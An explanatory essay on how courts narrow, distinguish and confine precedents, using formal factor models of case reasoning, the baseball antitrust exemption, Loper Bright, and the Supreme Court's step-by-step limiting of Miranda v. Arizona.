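Suppose a court fines the organisers of the free, noisy rally on the common because it damaged the grass. Brandt's case still requires a ruling for the resident in 64 possible cases. The rally decision requires a ruling for the council in the 32 cases where the grass is damaged and the resident has nothing in her favour, or only that the gathering was free. Together the two precedents settle 96 cases. If the court instead declares that Brandt won because her gathering was free *and* small, her case settles only 32. If it adds that the gathering was also short, her case settles 16, no more than under the result model.

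| What the court does | Cases that past decisions settle |
|---|---|
| Leaves Brandt's case alone | 64 |
| Distinguishes it because the rally damaged the grass | 96 |
| Reads "small" into the reason | 32 |
| Reads "small" and "short" into the reason | 16 |
| Overrules it | 0 |

The court cannot narrow the reason any further because it has run out of factors that favoured Brandt. Mullins calls the practice constrained overruling because it takes away part of the precedent's authority, as overruling does, but the old facts and result limit how much it can take away. He adds that it can never make a consistent set of cases inconsistent. This makes it safer for the law than overruling, but also harder to notice, since the new reading will not contradict the old results.

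One way to defend narrowing is to treat the absence of a factor as a factor for the other side. A judge could say that a large crowd counts for the council, and then distinguish Brandt's case because she drew a small one. Mullins accepts that this works in some disputes but gives two reasons why it cannot work in all. A court may not know whether a fact was present, and not knowing is a poor reason to conclude that it was absent. The absence of a fact may also favor neither side, as when nobody paid a bribe.

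Mullins does not think formal limits alone can stop a court from narrowing every precedent to its floor, so he looks for further limits in how later cases have received the decision. In one of his examples, a court rules that an airline may not turn away a passenger's assistance dog even though the dog poses a safety or hygiene risk. That dog was on a leash. In another, the court reaches the same result for the same reason, and the passenger had bought the dog a ticket. A later court that wants to let an airline refuse an assistance dog with neither leash nor ticket has to say that the leash was essential in the first case and the ticket in the second. No formal rule forbids this, but as more courts rely on the simple reason that an assistance dog may fly, that reason becomes more salient and harder to explain away. This is a plausible account of how lawyers react, though it protects only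 precedents that other courts have already used.

### Conflicting precedents and separate issues

Horty's models begin with a consistent set of past cases, but real courts do not always supply one. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example of two inconsistent decisions in trade secrets law. In the first case, the plaintiff had taken security measures but had disclosed the secret to outsiders, and competitors could discover it by taking the product apart. The plaintiff won. In the second, the security measures were the same and the product was equally easy to take apart, but the plaintiff had not disclosed the secret and the defendant had obtained it by deception. The second plaintiff had a stronger case than the first, yet the defendant won.

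A third dispute combines security measures, deception, disclosure and a product that competitors can take apart. The deception makes the plaintiff's position stronger than in the case the plaintiff won, so the plaintiff must win. But the disclosure makes the defendant's position stronger than in the case the defendant won, so the defendant must win too, and the factors cannot settle the dispute.

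Di Florio and her colleagues use information about the courts to resolve conflicts between precedents. Their logic records which court decided each case, when, and which courts bind which others. It excludes decisions by courts with no authority over the present one, and decisions that a competent court has since overruled. If precedents still conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. Cases decided in the same week cannot bind one another, because neither court could have read the other's reasons. This method gives one answer where Horty's models give two, but recording the courts' ranks or the decision dates differently can change which past results count.

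Another difficulty is that a realistic vocabulary of factors makes each precedent very weak. CATO's 26 factors allow 67,108,864 combinations, including some impossible ones in which the plaintiff both took security measures and took none. In one of Bench-Capon's example precedents, a plaintiff who took security measures and was deceived won even though the secret was obtainable elsewhere and outsiders had heard it. If the reason was the deception, the precedent dictates the outcome in 16,384 combinations under the reason model, or one in 4,096. A court could have many such precedents and rarely be bound by any of them.

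Bench-Capon splits each case into issues, which lets a precedent constrain some later cases that it otherwise would not. A plaintiff in a trade secrets case has to show that the information was a secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), the court held that the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade could be a trade secret even though others could easily copy it. The misappropriation was a breach of confidence. If courts compare whole cases, a lawyer can distinguish *Mason* from a dispute about a bribed employee in which nobody broke a confidence. If they compare issue by issue, that difference doesn't affect whether the information was secret, so *Mason* governs that question.

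Splitting has a similar effect on the common. Suppose the judges decide that damage to the grass and gatherings after dark raise a question of upkeep, separate from whether a gathering unfairly shuts other people out. Neither fact can then distinguish Brandt's case on the question of unfair exclusion, and her victory settles that question in 256 of the 1,024 cases instead of 64, though the resident must still win on upkeep.

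Whoever draws the boundaries therefore affects the answer. To make *Mason* apply, Bench-Capon had to count security measures as evidence that the information was valuable as well as that the plaintiff kept it secret. An earlier version of the scheme had not done this. He says the change fits the court's opinion, and it seems to. He also warns that the division of his cases into factors is his own and that nobody should rely on it in court.

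### What a new factor does

Every count so far is based on the assumption that the ten factors on the common are the only ones. Suppose the interpreter now recognises an eleventh, that the town has more than ten thousand residents. This favours the council because a larger population puts more pressure on the common. The town had fewer residents than that when Brandt sang.

There are now 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible cases. Brandt's case still forces 64 of them, all in a town below the threshold. If the town has since grown past ten thousand and never shrinks again, Brandt's case forces none of the cases that can still arise, because a judge can always point to the town's size, a factor on the council's side that Brandt's judges did not weigh. Under the rule without exceptions, the new factor changes nothing, and every free gathering still needs no permit.

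Under the reason model, the interpreter has done nothing wrong. It has not read new requirements into Brandt's reason or contradicted the old ranking, which still places the absence of a charge above noise and a busy hour. But the ranking never decides another case, because noise and a busy hour always come with the eleventh factor. An observer looking for narrowing in Mullins's sense would find none.

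The change can do more than make the precedent idle. Suppose the first choir to sing in the larger town matches Brandt's in every other respect, and the court fines it because the town has grown. That decision is also a precedent, and it requires the council to win whenever the resident has nothing in her favour beyond the gathering being free, small and short. That covers 256 of the 1,024 cases that can still arise. Brandt's case once protected 64 possible gatherings, but the decisions now require penalties for 256, even though they are consistent with one another and Brandt's own result still stands.

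It matters just as much whether the interpreter records the new factor as present in the old case. Suppose the eleventh factor is that houses stand beside the common. They are there in every future case, but they were also there when Brandt sang, and her judges did not mention them. An interpreter who adds the houses to the record of her case must conclude that the absence of a charge outweighed them too, and the precedent still forces the outcome in 64 of the 1,024 possible cases. If the interpreter treats the houses as a new consideration, the precedent forces none. Lamond's test of a fair distinction rules out this second approach, since a later court may not rely on a fact that was already there. But the formal models take the list of factors in each past case as given, so they will not detect a user breaking Lamond's rule when entering the data.

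The size of the effect depends on which side the factor favours. A new council factor that was absent from Brandt's case halves the share of possible cases that her victory settles, from one in 16 to one in 32. Ten such factors would reduce it to 64 cases in over a million. A new factor for the resident leaves the share unchanged, because a case with that factor is at least as strong for her as the same case without it. An interpreter who dislikes the precedent therefore has a reason to look only for new factors that favour the council, and each of these may be genuine.

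New factors can still be legitimate. Towns grow, and a legal system that could never take account of a new kind of fact would decide many cases badly. But the logic of precedent applies only to the factors someone has chosen, so whoever decides which facts count, which side they favour and which old cases contained them controls how far a precedent reaches.

### Whether the law improves when judges add facts

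The economists Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, built a model to examine whether judges make the law better or worse when they escape precedents by finding new facts. They were testing the hypothesis of Richard Posner, an American judge and scholar, that the common law converges on efficient rules, meaning roughly those that avoid more harm than they cost.

In the model, appellate judges have policy preferences, and changing a precedent takes effort. An early court bases its rule on one feature of the dispute. A later judge may distinguish the precedent by bringing in another feature that is material, in the sense that the efficient answer depends on it. She cannot move the line that the first court drew, but she can decide how the new feature affects cases on either side of it. She will distinguish the precedent only if the gain is worth the effort.

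Gennaioli and Shleifer find that judges with agendas pull the law away from efficiency, but that differences in judges' views also keep the law developing and make it more precise. Their central result, which they call the Cardozo theorem after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, is that the law's development is beneficial on average even when personal agendas drive it.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose gatherings vary in size and in noise, each on a scale from 0 to 1, every combination is equally common, and a permit is worth requiring when the two numbers add up to at least 1. The first court looks only at size and requires a permit from 0.5 upwards. It wrongly burdens large, quiet gatherings and wrongly lets off small, deafening ones. Later judges then bring in noise:

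| The law | Share of gatherings it treats wrongly |
|---|---|
| Size alone, with the line at 0.5 | 25% |
| A neutral judge adds noise: small gatherings need a permit from 0.75, large ones from 0.25 | 12.5% |
| A judge who leans towards residents sets these lines at 0.875 and 0.375 | 15.6% |
| A judge who leans towards the council sets them at 0.625 and 0.125 | 15.6% |
| A judge who detests permits exempts all small gatherings and sets the line for large ones at 0.75 | 37.5% |

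Moderately biased judges improve the law because making noise relevant helps more than their bias harms. The judge who detests permits makes the law worse. The result is good on average if such judges are rare enough or the difficulty of changing a precedent deters them, though that difficulty also deters moderate judges, who may have less to gain.

Even a long series of sensible judges may not reach the best rule. If the first court had disliked gatherings and drawn the line for size at 0.25, it would have treated 31.3 per cent of them wrongly. A neutral successor who also took noise into account in the best possible way would cut that to 15.6 per cent. She could not reach the 12.5 per cent possible with a better original line, because distinguishing does not let her move it. In a working paper, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005) conclude that the law converges on efficient rules "only under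 very special circumstances", whether judges overrule or distinguish.

The optimistic half of the result also depends on the new feature being material. Suppose a judge who strongly dislikes the permit rule exempts large gatherings on even-numbered dates. Raz's conditions allow this if Brandt still wins. Because the date has nothing to do with whether a permit is worthwhile, the rule now exempts about half of all large gatherings at random, though three-quarters of them ought to have a permit, and the share of wrong decisions rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent. Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that judges don't draw such distinctions, which may be reasonable for ordinary courts, since colleagues and appellants would ridicule them. When the feature is subtler, it is harder to tell whether it is relevant or merely convenient for the judge.

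Efficiency is also a different standard from fidelity to the first court. The judge who leans towards residents improves the law by Gennaioli and Shleifer's measure even if the first court would have rejected her view of what the common is for.

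## Confining a case to its facts

A court that confines a precedent to its facts repudiates its principle but preserves the old result for the same facts, whereas a court that distinguishes or narrows a precedent still applies its principle to some range of cases. For Rice and Boeglin, criticism alone does not repudiate a principle. Even if judges have called it dubious for decades, it binds lower courts until the court that laid it down replaces it.

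Judges also use "limited to its facts" in milder senses, such as that a new decision should not be read broadly, or that a principle they still accept does not reach the present dispute. The difference becomes clear when the court's membership changes. The Supreme Court has repeatedly cut back *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which requires police to warn suspects of their rights, but it has never repudiated the principle. A more sympathetic majority could therefore gradually expand *Miranda* again. If the Court had confined *Miranda* to its facts, that majority would have to overturn a decision that rejected the principle.

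Rice and Boeglin's textbook example comes from maritime law. In *Sea-Land Services v. Gaudet* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed the widow of a longshoreman, fatally injured in territorial waters, to sue for the loss of his companionship. In *Miles v. Apex Marine* (1990), it refused such damages to the mother of a murdered seaman. It said *Gaudet* applied "only in territorial waters" and only to longshoremen, but did not overrule it. This distinction is a little less arbitrary than they suggest, because the Court relied heavily on a statute that limits damages for the deaths of seamen and does not cover longshoremen. Still, a federal appeals court soon called what was left of *Gaudet* "virtually meaningless".

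In *Miles*, the Court preserved the old result for longshoremen while deciding a seaman's case. Rice and Boeglin report that in every instance they found, the court likewise preserved the old result in a case with different facts. A court's statement preserving the old result is therefore always dictum, and nobody knows how well it will work until a case with the old facts arises.

### Which facts have to match

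The Court in *Miles* at least named the facts that mattered. Most courts say only that an old case is confined to its facts, so later judges have to choose which facts count. Suppose the town's highest court confined Ada Brandt's case without saying which facts mattered. Her case would settle one of the 1,024 possible disputes counted earlier if a new gathering had to match hers in all ten factors, 128 if it only had to be free, small and short, and 512 if it only had to be free.

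A judge applying a principle still in force would choose among these by asking why Brandt won, but the court has now rejected the reason she won. Even the most modest reasoning from precedent no longer works. Under the result model, a choir identical to Brandt's except that it sang quietly would have to win, because its claim would be stronger than hers. Once the court has confined her case, that choir may lose for being quieter, because a judge no longer has to show that a difference matters.

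In 1961 the Supreme Court limited to its "precise facts" a 1929 decision against a railway worker named Rock, who had got his job by fraud. Justice Felix Frankfurter joked that the majority must have meant the relevant facts, and not that the plaintiff had to be named Rock. This left later courts to work out which facts were relevant, and they struggled with it for years.

The tax treatment of stolen money shows what can happen when a court confines a case to its facts. In 1946 the Supreme Court held in *Commissioner v. Wilcox* that a bookkeeper owed no income tax on money he had embezzled, because he had no honest claim to it. In 1952, in a case about extortion, it rejected that reasoning and held that the proceeds of fraud are taxable, but it limited *Wilcox* to its facts. The next year a federal appeals court heard the case of two brothers who had embezzled a huge sum from their family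 business. *Wilcox* still seemed to cover embezzlement, but the majority found other differences and taxed the brothers. A dissenting judge called these "distinctions without a difference". The limited precedent produced a good deal of litigation, but according to Rice and Boeglin, every appeals court that faced the question after 1952 ruled for the government. The Supreme Court overruled *Wilcox* in 1961.

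### The baseball exemption

The best-known confined case in the United States concerns professional baseball. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids monopolies and agreements that restrain trade, but it applies only to commerce that crosses state or national borders. A Baltimore club from the failed Federal League sued the two established major leagues under the Act. In *Federal Baseball* (1922) the Supreme Court ruled against the club. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the clubs' business was giving exhibitions, which are local affairs, and that the teams' travel between states was incidental.

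By the middle of the century the U.S. Supreme Court had a much broader idea of interstate commerce, and Holmes's reasoning in *Federal Baseball* no longer fitted it. In *Toolson v. New York Yankees, Inc.* (1953), a majority kept baseball's antitrust exemption in an opinion of about a page. It followed *Federal Baseball* only "so far as" that decision determined that Congress had not intended the antitrust laws to cover baseball. This was a new reason, since Holmes had written about the nature of commerce. The majority added that baseball had developed for thirty years on the understanding that it was exempt, that Congress had considered the matter and left it alone, and that the Court was affirming the lower courts' judgments "without re-examination of the underlying issues".

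Boxing promoters and theatre owners then asked for the same treatment. Both gave local exhibitions, so the original reason for the exemption should have covered them, but the Court refused them in 1955. The football player William Radovich then sued, alleging that the clubs had blacklisted him. In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court let his suit go ahead and limited the 1922 rule to the business of organised baseball. The majority admitted that on "a clean slate" it would have no doubt that the Act covered baseball too, but it kept the exemption because owners had invested enormous sums in reliance on it.

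In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court faced facts the same as, or close to, those of the earlier case. The St. Louis Cardinals had traded the outfielder Curt Flood to another club without his consent, relying on the reserve clause, a contract term that let a club keep control of a player indefinitely. The Court ruled against Flood. It accepted that baseball was interstate commerce and called the sport's antitrust exemption an "established aberration", but one in which Congress had acquiesced. In dissent, Justice William Douglas called it "a derelict in the stream of the law".

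In the Curt Flood Act of 1998, Congress brought the employment of major league players under the antitrust laws and told courts to draw no conclusion from this about franchises, broadcasting or the minor leagues. The Supreme Court mentioned baseball's exemption in passing in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when the body that runs American college sport asked for lenient treatment under the Sherman Act. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for a unanimous Court that it had "once dallied with something that looks a bit like an antitrust exemption" for baseball, and had refused to extend it to other sports. Many lawyers took this as an invitation to challenge what was left of the exemption.

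So far nobody has got the Court to accept a challenge. Four former minor league teams sued after Major League Baseball cut them from its reorganised system. Chaljub (2025) writes that they expected to lose in the lower courts and wanted to reach the Supreme Court, but the league settled, probably because it feared that the justices would abolish the exemption. *Baseball's Antitrust Exemption Escapes High Court Review* (Perlman, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the Court declined to hear a case in which minor league players accused the clubs of colluding to pay them "poverty level" wages.

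A dispute in Puerto Rico then tested what "the facts" of *Federal Baseball* are. Thomas Axon ran a team in the island's top professional league, which is independent of Major League Baseball. He offered to invest about $2 million in the team's public stadium in return for a fifteen-year lease. When the mayor of San Juan refused, Axon said publicly that the team might have to move. The league suspended him and later took away his franchise without compensation. He sued under the Sherman Act, arguing that the Court had limited the exemption to the facts of the 1922 case and that this league was neither a party to that case nor a successor to one.

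The First Circuit rejected the argument in *Cangrejeros de Santurce Baseball Club, LLC v. Liga de Béisbol Profesional* (2025). It reasoned that the Supreme Court had always described the exemption by an activity, staging professional games, and never by who staged them. It added that the reserve clause in Flood's case had not been directly at issue in 1922 either. It also held that deciding who owns a team is central to that activity, because owners decide which players to hire. Broadcasting deals and food stalls might fall outside it.

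A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *Cangrejeros de Santurce Baseball Club, LLC v. Liga de Béisbol Profesional*, argues that the court chose the wrong facts. When the justices wrote of "organized" baseball in 1957, the phrase meant the major leagues and their affiliated minor leagues, and all three Supreme Court cases arose from the reserve system that held those leagues together. The comment warns that if being paid to play baseball is enough for the exemption to apply, it might cover college teams should the law come to treat their players as employees.

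The First Circuit is more persuasive on wording, since Holmes did write about a kind of business, but the comment is more persuasive on purpose, at least if the Court kept the exemption to protect people who had invested in reliance on it. No court before this litigation had applied the exemption outside Major League Baseball and its affiliates. The First Circuit answered that reliance was only one of several grounds given in *Flood*, alongside Congress's silence and the special character of the sport. Both readings are consistent with every result the Supreme Court has reached in baseball cases since 1922.

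Axon asked the Supreme Court to overrule the three baseball cases or, failing that, to limit them to their facts. The Court declined to hear his case on March 2, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cangrejeros de Santurce v. Liga de Béisbol*. The exemption therefore survives, and it is now broader in the First Circuit, which covers Puerto Rico and part of New England. The appeals court had also revived Axon's civil rights claim and sent back his claims under Puerto Rico's antitrust law. Law360's *Cangrejeros de Santurce Baseball Club, LLC et al v. Liga de Beisbol* reports that a federal judge refused later in March to move the case to the local courts.

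### Rejecting a principle and leaving the result in doubt

Courts sometimes reject a precedent's reasoning but put off overruling it. In *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), the Supreme Court let taxpayers challenge federal spending that supported religious schools, although taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government spends its money. In *Hein* (2007), taxpayers objected to government conferences that promoted religious charities. The leading opinion called it "a complete fiction" that such spending measurably harms an individual taxpayer. It turned the taxpayers away because the executive branch had paid for the conferences from its general budget, whereas Congress itself had directed the spending in *Flast*. In *Arizona Christian School Tuition Organization v. Winn* (2011), the Court turned away taxpayers who challenged a tax credit for donations to organisations that paid for private schooling,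 much of it religious, reasoning that a tax credit is not spending.

Rice and Boeglin reject Re's view that this was narrowing. They argue that the Court has repudiated the principle behind *Flast* and now insists on a general rule against taxpayers' suits, but has not said whether it will keep or overrule the result. They think it will probably not say until somebody brings a case with nearly identical facts. In *Hein*, Justice Antonin Scalia wanted to overrule *Flast* and complained that his colleagues had sent it back to the lower courts weakened but "yet somehow technically alive".

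A court can also confine a case without using the word, by adopting a test that hardly any new case can pass. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to claim damages from federal agents who had searched him unlawfully, and by 1980 it had allowed two more kinds of claim against federal officials. In 2017 it said that even a "modest extension" of these three decisions counts as an extension, and told judges to refuse one wherever there is reason to think that Congress should decide. The three results still stand, but Rice and Boeglin would have preferred the Court to say openly that it had dropped the principle, since people with hopeless claims now have to argue about whether their circumstances are "special".

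### Keeping the results of a whole method

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court did something similar on a far larger scale. Under *Chevron* (1984), when a statute that a government agency administered was ambiguous, federal judges had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have read the statute differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

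That removed the stated reason for a large body of decisions. In *Chevron* itself, the Court had let the Environmental Protection Agency treat a whole industrial plant as a single source of pollution, because this was a reasonable reading of the Clean Air Act. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the holdings in such decisions "that specific agency actions are lawful" were still protected by stare decisis "despite our change in interpretive methodology". Reliance on *Chevron* was not, by itself, a special justification for overruling one. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, thought that courts eager to get rid of an old decision could always find something else to call a special justification.

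Unlike a court that confines a case to its facts, the majority left the scope of the old holdings unchanged, so later courts had to determine what that scope was. Two panels of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit soon gave answers that are hard to reconcile.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court found the statute governing federal family planning grants ambiguous and accepted a regulation that forbade funded clinics to refer patients for abortions. In 2021 the government instead required referrals on request, and Tennessee lost its grant for refusing to comply. In August 2024 a divided panel refused to restore the money while the case continued. The majority held that *Rust* still bound it on the meaning of the statute, including the finding of ambiguity, so the government could change its rule. The dissenting judge thought that only *Rust*'s approval of the old regulation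 still bound the court.

The other dispute was about rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The appeals court in Washington had upheld such rules in 2016 by deferring to the communications regulator. The regulator brought back similar rules in 2024, and a Sixth Circuit panel struck them down in January 2025. The judges noted that the new order was not the same "specific agency action" as the old one, so the assurance in *Loper Bright* did not protect it. The Washington court's decisions would not have bound the Sixth Circuit anyway. But if the clinic panel had reasoned this way, *Rust* would not have applied to the 2021 regulation.

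The disagreement resembles the one about baseball. If an old decision survives as an interpretation of the statute, it can support new regulations, even one that reverses the regulation the Court originally approved. If it survives only as approval of a particular regulation, an agency that reissues its rules in slightly different words may no longer be able to rely on it.

### Why courts confine cases

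Courts seldom explain why they confine a case instead of overruling it. When they do, they usually cite reliance, meaning that people have arranged their affairs around the old decision. Confining the case protects those people if they relied on its particular facts. Baseball owners, for example, had built their business on their exemption from antitrust law, but by 1957 no football league could reasonably have believed itself exempt. The Court could therefore correct its mistake outside baseball without ruining the owners.

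Rice and Boeglin suspect two less respectable motives. One is to avoid the rules on overruling. They found no justice who had ever asked, before confining a case, for the special justification that the Supreme Court requires for overruling one. A three-judge panel of a federal appeals court may not overrule an earlier panel, but many panels have confined earlier decisions to their facts. Scalia once proposed confining a Supreme Court decision that was twelve days old.

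Confining a case also lets the Court get around its own ban on prospective overruling, the practice of changing a rule for the future while judging past conduct by the old one. The Court did this often in the 1960s but later gave it up, partly because it made changing the law too easy for judges. Confining a case similarly spares people from the new rule, and does so permanently, but only on the old facts. Scalia denounced prospective overruling as "the born enemy of *stare decisis*" but was also, by one account, the justice most eager to confine cases.

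The other motive for confining a case is to avoid attention. Politicians promise to get decisions overturned, but Rice and Boeglin found none who had promised to get one confined. The law professor Pamela Karlan has remarked that a judge who limits a case to its facts can truthfully deny having voted to overrule it. Rice and Boeglin concede that they have not tested whether the public notices confining less than overruling. The known examples, such as cases on maritime deaths and embezzlers' taxes, would have attracted little notice whatever the Court did. The suspicion that courts confine cases to avoid attention is part of a wider dispute about stealth, which also concerns narrowing.

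### Two objections and Dworkin's reply

The most obvious objection to confining a case to its facts is that it makes judges decide cases without a principle. A judge who treats two people differently must ordinarily explain why the difference between them matters, but a judge who applies a confined case need only find that a difference exists. Flood and Radovich both complained that clubs had combined to control where a player could work, but only Radovich could sue.

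The other objection is that confining a case makes the law contradict itself. On the traditional view, associated with the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, a court that rejects an earlier decision declares that it never was the law. If so, a court that confines a case declares that a rule is not the law while continuing to enforce it. Defenders can reply that stare decisis always requires judges to apply some decisions they think mistaken, and that confining such a decision at least reduces how often they apply it. Rice and Boeglin take the reply seriously but see a difference between declining to reopen a doubtful question and reopening it, answering it, and ignoring the answer for one group of people.

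Dworkin had worked out a better defence in *Hard Cases* (1975), though he was writing about mistakes in general. He asked how an ideal judge, Hercules, could find principles that justify the whole body of past statutes and decisions when some of them are bound to be wrong. Dworkin distinguished a decision's specific authority, which is its power to bring about the consequences it lays down, from its gravitational force, which is its pull on later cases outside its terms. The gravitational force comes from fairness, which requires that if the law has given something to one person, it ought to give the same to others in a similar position.

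A decision that Hercules classifies as a mistake loses its gravitational force. If its specific authority survives, Dworkin calls it an embedded mistake. His example is a statute that limits liability for aircraft accidents. Hercules may be unable to fit the statute with any principle he accepts, but he must still apply it to aircraft accidents because he cannot repeal it. He will not treat it as a reason to limit anyone else's liability. A mistake that loses its specific authority as well is corrigible, and a court can discard it.

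This answers much of the charge that confining lacks principle. Radovich's opponents wanted the exemption because baseball had it, which is an argument from fairness. But nobody is entitled to share in a mistake, so the Court could refuse them on principle even though it had no principled reason to exempt baseball. The objection about contradiction is also somewhat weaker, because Hercules holds only one principle while obeying an order that does not follow from it.

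Dworkin did not let Hercules call a decision a mistake just because it was inconvenient. An account of the law that dismisses many past decisions is weak, so Hercules must show that his account is stronger if it treats the decision as a mistake. He can do so by showing that lawyers no longer find the principle behind the decision persuasive, and so it is unlikely to lead to similar decisions, or by showing that the principle is unjust. By 1957 the first was easy to show for *Federal Baseball*, since the Court had already refused to apply Holmes's reasoning to boxing and the theatre.

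The defence is incomplete, however, especially for the courts that confine cases most conspicuously. A mistake is embedded only if something outside the judge's control preserves it, such as the supremacy of the legislature or a strict duty to follow precedent. A trial judge in 1960 who thought the baseball exemption absurd was bound in this way. The Supreme Court could have overruled *Federal Baseball* at any time, so for that Court the mistake was corrigible. Dworkin's distinction explains why the mistake should not spread, but not why it should survive. The Court needed a further reason to keep the result, and the most plausible one is reliance.

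### Limits on the practice

Reliance is also the only justification that Rice and Boeglin accept, and they expect it to be enough only very rarely. People must have built something on the old decision that they could not reasonably be expected to rebuild under the new rule. They must also have relied mainly on the facts of the decided cases rather than on the wider principle. *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that upheld limits on dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, fails this second condition. Congress relied on it to create many other independent agencies, with boards of different sizes and terms, so it would make no sense to protect only the agency that was in the lawsuit.

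Some decisions should be overruled entirely, however much people have relied on them. Whole towns had arranged their schools, railways and property around the rulings that permitted racial segregation, but a court that merely confined those rulings to their facts would have disgraced itself.

If a court confines a case, Rice and Boeglin want it to say so, to list the facts that a later case must share, and to choose those facts by asking what people relied on. In the Puerto Rico case, this last rule would have had the First Circuit ask whether the island's league had ever planned its affairs around the exemption, rather than how to define baseball. They would also apply the legal safeguards earlier, requiring the Supreme Court to have its special justification and hear argument from those affected before it repudiates a principle, because by the time it chooses between confining and overruling,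 it has already done most of the damage to the precedent.

They add that a decision to confine should itself bind later courts, so that overruling a confined case is as hard as reviving an overruled one. On that view, the Court was wrong to overrule *Wilcox* in 1961 after promising to keep it. It would also have to keep the baseball exemption as long as the owners rely on it, no matter how many justices think the 1922 decision absurd.

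## Narrowing a precedent in steps

A court can reject a precedent's principle in a single decision by confining the case to its facts, or it can narrow the precedent in steps, sometimes over half a century. At each step it can truthfully say that the precedent still governs some cases. The US Supreme Court has limited *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which led to the warnings that American police read to suspects, in at least seven later cases without overruling it. It also spent decades weakening *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), on the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies, and on 29 June 2026 it overruled what was left.

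### *Miranda* before 2000

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government may not compel anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. Ernesto Miranda confessed to kidnapping and rape after two hours with the Phoenix police, who had not told him that he could have a lawyer present. The prosecution showed the jury his confession and won a conviction, which the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that questioning in custody puts so much pressure on a suspect that his answers count as compelled unless the police first warn him. They must tell him that he may stay silent, that the prosecution may use his words, and that he may have a lawyer, free if he cannot pay. The prosecution then bears a "heavy burden" of showing that he gave up these rights. Warren added that the prosecution could not use unwarned answers even to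 contradict a defendant's testimony.

The Court first dropped the protection against using unwarned statements to challenge a defendant's testimony. In *Harris v. New York* (1971), a man on trial for selling heroin told the jury that he had sold baking powder, and the prosecutor confronted him with what he had told the police without proper warnings. A majority allowed this, calling Warren's remark in *Miranda* "not at all necessary to the Court's holding". The prosecution in *Miranda* had used the confession to prove its case, not to answer the defendant's testimony. After *Harris*, prosecutors still could not use unwarned answers as part of their main evidence, but they could use them to contradict a defendant who testified.

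In *Michigan v. Tucker* (1974), the Court abandoned much more of *Miranda*'s reasoning than it needed to decide the case. The police had questioned a rape suspect two months before the *Miranda* decision, without telling him that he could have a free lawyer. The friend he named as his alibi gave evidence against him. The Court could have admitted the friend's evidence because the officers had no way of knowing the new rules. Justice William Rehnquist instead wrote that the warnings "were not themselves rights protected by the Constitution" but measures to protect such a right. Prosecutors still could not use the suspect's own words as main evidence, but the Court had abandoned Warren's premise that an unwarned answer is a compelled one.

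Lawyers call rules of this kind prophylactic. Caminker explains in *Miranda and Some Puzzles of "Prophylactic" Rules* that they seem to give people more protection than the underlying right requires, and that *Miranda* is perhaps the best-known example. If the warnings are only a safeguard, a court can weigh them against other interests. In *New York v. Quarles* (1984), police caught a rape suspect in a supermarket, found his holster empty and asked him where the gun was without first warning him. He told them. The Court admitted both the answer and the gun, creating an exception for questions that officers ask to protect the public. The rule still covered ordinary questioning, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor complained that the exception made a clear rule less clear.

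O'Connor herself wrote the opinion that set the next limit. In *Oregon v. Elstad* (1985), officers visited an eighteen-year-old at home, and he admitted, before they gave him any warning, that he had been at the scene of a burglary. At the police station they warned him and he confessed in full. The Court excluded the first remark but admitted the confession, reasoning that a proper warning ordinarily cures an earlier omission. Police who had failed to warn a suspect could now warn him and question him again. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, called this a "potentially crippling blow to Miranda".

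In *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), the Court considered whether *Miranda* was constitutional law. A 1968 statute told federal judges to admit any voluntary confession, with or without warnings. Federal prosecutors had mostly ignored it, but in 1999 an appeals court applied it, reasoning from *Tucker* and the cases after it that the Constitution did not require the warnings and Congress could replace them. Rehnquist, by then chief justice, rejected this for a majority of seven. Dorf and Friedman (2000), in *Shared Constitutional Interpretation*, record that the Court called *Miranda* "a constitutional decision", which meant Congress could not override it.

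*Dickerson* restored the rule's constitutional status, but Rehnquist kept every exception to it, remarking that these showed only that "no constitutional rule is immutable". The exceptions also helped to save the precedent. Cassell (2001), a law professor who had argued for the statute, notes that the Court kept *Miranda* partly because it found that the rule did no significant harm to law enforcement. Rehnquist attributed this partly to the later cases, which had made the rule less of a burden on the police.

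### *Miranda* since 2000

Four years later, in *United States v. Patane*, the Court considered a pistol that police had found after a suspect interrupted his warnings to say that he knew his rights, then told a detective where he kept the gun. His answer was inadmissible, but five justices admitted the pistol. Three of them reasoned that a mere failure to warn does not break any constitutional rule, so courts had nothing to deter. The other two thought it unnecessary to decide that question. Justice David Souter, dissenting, called the decision an "unjustifiable invitation" to ignore *Miranda* whenever officers hope to find physical evidence. On the same day, however, the Court excluded a confession in *Missouri v. Seibert*, ruling that *Elstad* did not protect the police tactic of deliberately obtaining a confession without warnings, then giving the warnings and having the suspect repeat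 it.

*Berghuis v. Thompkins* (2010) changed what happens after the warnings. Van Chester Thompkins, a suspect in a shooting, heard his rights and then said almost nothing for about two and three-quarter hours. An officer asked whether he prayed to God to forgive him for the shooting, and he said yes. By five votes to four, the Court held that his silence had not invoked his right to silence, because a suspect must claim that right clearly, and that he had given the right up by answering. The police still had to give the warnings, but the prosecution's heavy burden of proving that a suspect had given up the right became light. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the decision "turns *Miranda* upside down", since a suspect must now speak to invoke the right to silence.

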